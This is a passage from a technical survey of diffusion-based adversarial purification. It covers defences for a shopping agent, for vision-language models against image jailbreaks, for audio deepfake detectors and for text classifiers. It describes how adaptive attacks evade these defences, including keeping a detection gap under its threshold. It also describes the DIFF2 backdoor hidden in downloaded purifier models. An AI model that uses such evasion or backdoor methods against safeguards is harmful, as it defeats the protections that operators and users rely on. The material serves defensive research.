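Most of the experiments use Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a purifier from 2025 that adds more noise to the regions a network attends to most. On clean shop pages, DC lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points when it shrank the page and by 3.0 points when it split the page into tiles. The difference was larger on TextVQA, a set of questions about photographs that contain text, where accuracy fell by 35.7 points with shrinking and 4.0 with tiling.

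The 4.0 figure requires a vote over 20 purified copies. With a single copy, DC lowered the score by 10.8 points even with tiles, because random draws garble different words. Purifying one TextVQA photograph takes 1.41 seconds on an H100 graphics card, so 20 copies take about 28 seconds if run one after another.

Tiling is not always enough. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, shrinking the image lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points, 32.3 points more than tiling did. DC with tiles therefore still lowered the score by about 26 points, which is too much for an agent that has to read text.

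A defender can't solve this loss of accuracy by purifying only the unimportant parts of a page, because attackers target the parts that matter. Lin and colleagues found that purifying just the product photos lowered accuracy about as much as purifying everything, while purifying only the rest of the page barely lowered it. On TextVQA, attacks confined to the strokes of letters succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area without text.

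### Attackers who know the agent's defence

Lin and colleagues first prepared attacks against the undefended agent, then ran a new attack through each defence. The new attack took 60 steps, used exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers, and averaged over two random runs per step. The table gives the agent's accuracy on attacked pages. Each row is based on 60 pages, except the last two, which are based on only 20.

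| Defence | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise without denoising | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| One noise level for the whole page | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC with more background noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
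| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

DC clearly beats JPEG compression and plain noise with a similar loss of clean accuracy, including under the adaptive attack. But its true robustness is probably below 57.5%. In a check on ten pages, DC kept 70% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 75% at 24/255, which is a possible sign of gradient masking. In another check, on 20 pages, three times as many attack steps and a restart lowered the accuracy of the purifier with one noise level from 95% to 80%, while DC lost only 2.5 points. Lin and colleagues did not run these checks on the version with more background noise, so its 80.8% is less certain.

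The methods that adapt noise to the input did not help. DC was about as robust without its attention mask as with it. The mask covers 15% of the page and the five photos fill about 30%, so even with the mask, much of the area open to attack receives only the lower noise level. SSNI, which estimates how much noise each image needs, did worse than a fixed level. For the same loss of clean accuracy, accuracy against the unaware attacker on all 60 pages was 75.0% with a fixed level and 56.7% with SSNI. Smooth changes to a photo barely affected SSNI's estimate, even though the attacker had not tried to manipulate it.

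These tests cover a single choice on a simple page. The product photos also come from ImageNet, which the diffusion model was trained on, so real shop photos might be harder to purify.

### Purifiers for vision-language models

Two earlier defences target vision-language models more generally. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces DiffPure-VLM, which combines DiffPure with a model fine-tuned to tolerate Gaussian noise. The purifier does not have to restore the image perfectly, because the fine-tuned model can handle some remaining noise. The defence is meant to stop jailbreaks, in which an altered image sent with a harmful request makes the model answer when it should refuse.

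DiffPure-VLM's algorithm starts from a finished adversarial image. This setup represents an attacker who cannot adapt to the defence, unless the image was optimised through the purifier. DiffPure-VLM also shrinks images to fit its diffusion model and enlarges them afterwards. The paper reports that this resizing can introduce artefacts that the fine-tuning did not cover, and describes the defence as preliminary.

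DiffCAP (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*) is designed to add as little noise as possible. It adds noise in stages and tracks the image's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents the image. When a similarity test on these embeddings indicates that there is enough noise, DiffCAP stops adding noise and denoises the image.

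One of DiffCAP's published tests used APGD, a version of PGD, to attack CLIP, a model that matches images with text, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With DiffCAP, CLIP's accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, was 82.6% on clean images and 80.9% under attack. Lin and colleagues reproduced these figures closely. Adaptive attacks have caused much larger drops against other purifiers, so this attack probably did not account for DiffCAP.

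DiffCAP did badly on the shop pages, where the attacker can make much larger changes. Against attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence, it kept 30.0% accuracy on the full 60 pages, less than JPEG compression did. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of its stopping rule, and none exceeded 35.0%. DiffCAP was more useful against small changes. On TextVQA at 8/255, accuracy under such attacks was 60.6% with DiffCAP and 22.8% without a defence, though DC reached 87.6%. DiffCAP adds little noise, which probably explains both its small loss of clean accuracy and its weakness against large changes.

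### Detecting fake speech

An audio deepfake detector decides whether a recording contains real or synthetic speech. An attacker can add a faint disturbance to a fake recording so that the detector classifies it as real. Purification is risky here because the detector relies on subtle traces left by the speech synthesiser, and a diffusion model may remove them along with the attack.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore purify only suspicious recordings. Their method, DGAP, turns each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and purifies that picture with an image diffusion model. They fine-tuned the model on both real and fake speech so that it would not treat every trace of synthesis as an error. DGAP works as follows:

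1. Purify a copy of the recording lightly.
2. Compute the gap d = s(original) − s(purified copy), where s is the detector's score for real speech.
3. If d is greater than μ + γσ, purify the original strongly. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on recordings without an attack, and γ sets how strict the test is.
4. Otherwise, leave the recording unchanged.
5. Run the detector on the result.

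Light purification should barely change the score of an ordinary recording but should disrupt an attack, which depends on a precise disturbance.

The table gives equal error rates for two detectors, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of real recordings rejected. Lower is better, and 50% is no better than guessing. Quantisation rounds the sound wave to fewer levels. All attacks are ℓ∞ attacks with the same budget.

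| Detector and defence | No attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, no defence | 1.17% | 61.92% | 64.17% |
| AASIST, quantisation | 4.08% | 4.08% | 16.67% |
| AASIST, DiffPure | 4.11% | 9.17% | 26.67% |
| AASIST, DGAP | 1.83% | 4.25% | 25.00% |
| RawGAT-ST, no defence | 1.25% | 21.04% | 23.33% |
| RawGAT-ST, quantisation | 2.17% | 9.16% | 20.00% |
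| RawGAT-ST, DiffPure | 3.17% | 9.25% | 14.17% |
| RawGAT-ST, DGAP | 1.67% | 4.33% | 13.33% |

DGAP roughly halves DiffPure's error rate when the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and it does less harm to ordinary recordings. Its advantage under attack nearly disappears if the attacker knows about the defence. The last column is based on 120 fake and 120 real recordings, so a gap of 0.83 points corresponds to one recording of each kind. DGAP beats DiffPure by two recordings of each kind on AASIST and by one on RawGAT-ST, but simple quantisation beats both on AASIST.

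Kayhan and Yan traced the loss to the test in step 3. DGAP flagged 93.0% of attacked recordings for AASIST and 94.4% for RawGAT-ST when the attacker was unaware of it, but only 33.3% and 34.2% under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attacker kept the gap just below the threshold, so most of the altered recordings skipped strong purification. Kayhan and Yan suggest randomly varying the strength of the light purification or using several strengths.

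A stronger attack might do more damage. Kayhan and Yan used BPDA with 20 steps and eight runs per step because exact gradients were too computationally demanding, and they warn that more steps or runs could raise the error rates. BPDA is a poor test of diffusion purifiers. On CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues measured 86.08% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA but 41.76% with exact gradients. DGAP purifies only the strength of each frequency. It copies the phase (where each wave is in its cycle) from the input, so an attacker could try to hide changes there.

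DGAP is also slow. On an RTX A6000 graphics card, it takes an average of 8 to 15 seconds to process an ordinary recording, depending on the detector, and 31 to 52 seconds to process an attacked one.

### Purifying text

A purifier can add a little noise to a pixel, but it can't do the same to a word, because there are no intermediate values between "good" and "poor". Attackers on text classifiers face the same restriction, so they replace words with near-synonyms or introduce misspellings until the classifier errs, while keeping the sentence understandable to a reader.

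MaskPure hides randomly chosen words instead of adding Gaussian noise, then uses a masked language model to predict the hidden words from their context. It repeats this with other random choices. If an attacker has changed "a delightful film" to "a delightfull film", a run that hides the misspelled word will probably replace it with an ordinary one, but a run that hides only "film" will leave the misspelling in place.

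Attacks that change several words are harder to remove. If each run hides 30% of the words at random, for example, it removes a single altered word 30% of the time but all three altered words only about 3% of the time. Any altered words that remain can also distort how the language model fills the gaps. Hiding more words would help but would also erase more of the meaning, much as a larger t* does with images.

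DiffuseDef keeps numerical noise but adds it inside the classifier. An encoder turns the sentence into a list of numbers called a hidden state. DiffuseDef adds noise to this state, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in several steps, and combines several denoised versions before the final layer picks a label.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report that DiffuseDef reached state-of-the-art robust accuracy under common black-box and white-box attacks, and that MaskPure matched or beat contemporary defences without adversarial training. In their June 2026 survey, they found no published adaptive attack that had broken either of these or CoDefend, which combines an image purifier with a protective text prefix for vision-language models. But they describe all three defences as unaudited in the most important sense, because nobody has shown that the reported gains survive an adaptive attack through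 the purifier.

As with Square Attack on DiffPure, randomness may have weakened the existing tests, because many text attacks keep a substitution only if it lowers the classifier's confidence. An adaptive attacker would average the classifier's confidence over many runs before choosing each word. For DiffuseDef, the attacker could also differentiate through the denoising steps and use the gradients to rank substitutions.

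Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey also covers diffusion models that write attacks on language models.

### Unfamiliar data

A hospital or satellite operator may want to use a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs because collecting enough specialised images is expensive. Du and colleagues tested how much the training data matters by defending a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on three different datasets. They used discrete-step purifiers, attacked them using exact gradients and perturbations of up to 8/255, and averaged the classifier's scores over 50 purified copies of each image.

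| Training data of the diffusion model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 35.48% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.43% | 37.89% |
| Food images | 82.75% | 7.65% |

CINIC-10 combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so its data is familiar. Its small lead could be due to chance, since the test used 510 images. The food images are a better test, and the purifier trained on them gave almost no protection.

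The drop in clean accuracy understates this failure. Switching from CIFAR-10 to food images lowered clean accuracy by eight points, which a developer might accept, but cut robust accuracy by more than three quarters. A plausible reason is that a diffusion model can preserve the rough content of an image unlike its training data without having learned which fine details belong in it, so it cannot reliably distinguish those details from an attack.

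For a specialised use, the developer therefore needs a diffusion model trained on similar data and needs to test the complete system with an adaptive attack. Du and colleagues suggest that more varied training data could help, but results with CINIC-10 cannot show whether it does because the dataset already contains the images the classifier was trained to recognise. Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned an image model on speech spectrograms, which avoids the most obvious data mismatch. But they tested it only on recordings from the same benchmark and left other datasets to future work.

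### A backdoor in the purifier

Even a model trained on suitable data may be unsafe if it comes from someone else. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, showed at the USENIX Security conference that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a diffusion model. Their attack, DIFF2, takes place before the defender installs the model:

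1. The attacker chooses a trigger, a pattern that can be added to any image.
2. The attacker modifies a diffusion model so that it processes images with the trigger differently, turning them into images from a distribution of the attacker's choice. It processes all other images normally.
3. A defender downloads the model and places it in front of a classifier.
4. The attacker submits an image with the trigger, and the purifier itself helps to cause the error.

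An earlier version of the paper, *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024), explains that the attack builds its own noising and denoising processes into the model. The attacker does not need to compute gradients through the purifier for each new image.

Li and colleagues report that DIFF2 significantly lowered accuracy after purification on several benchmark datasets and classifiers. It also lowered certified accuracy when a diffusion model was the denoiser in randomised smoothing.

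The smoothing theorem still holds with a backdoored denoiser, but a trigger whose ℓ2 norm exceeds the certified radius can change the prediction. A certificate computed for the altered image may then have a smaller radius or apply to the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, even a trigger within the usual ℓ∞ budget can have an ℓ2 norm larger than most certified radii. A developer who measures certified accuracy only on clean images will not notice the problem.

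Ordinary attacks may also fail to reveal the backdoor, because PGD searches for changes that raise the loss on one image and may not find the trigger. Li and colleagues explored possible countermeasures, which they describe as promising directions for future research. A defender can avoid this risk by training the diffusion model from scratch on trusted data, but then purification loses much of its convenience. Many published defences, including DGAP and the one-step denoiser that Carlini and colleagues used for certification, start from a public model.
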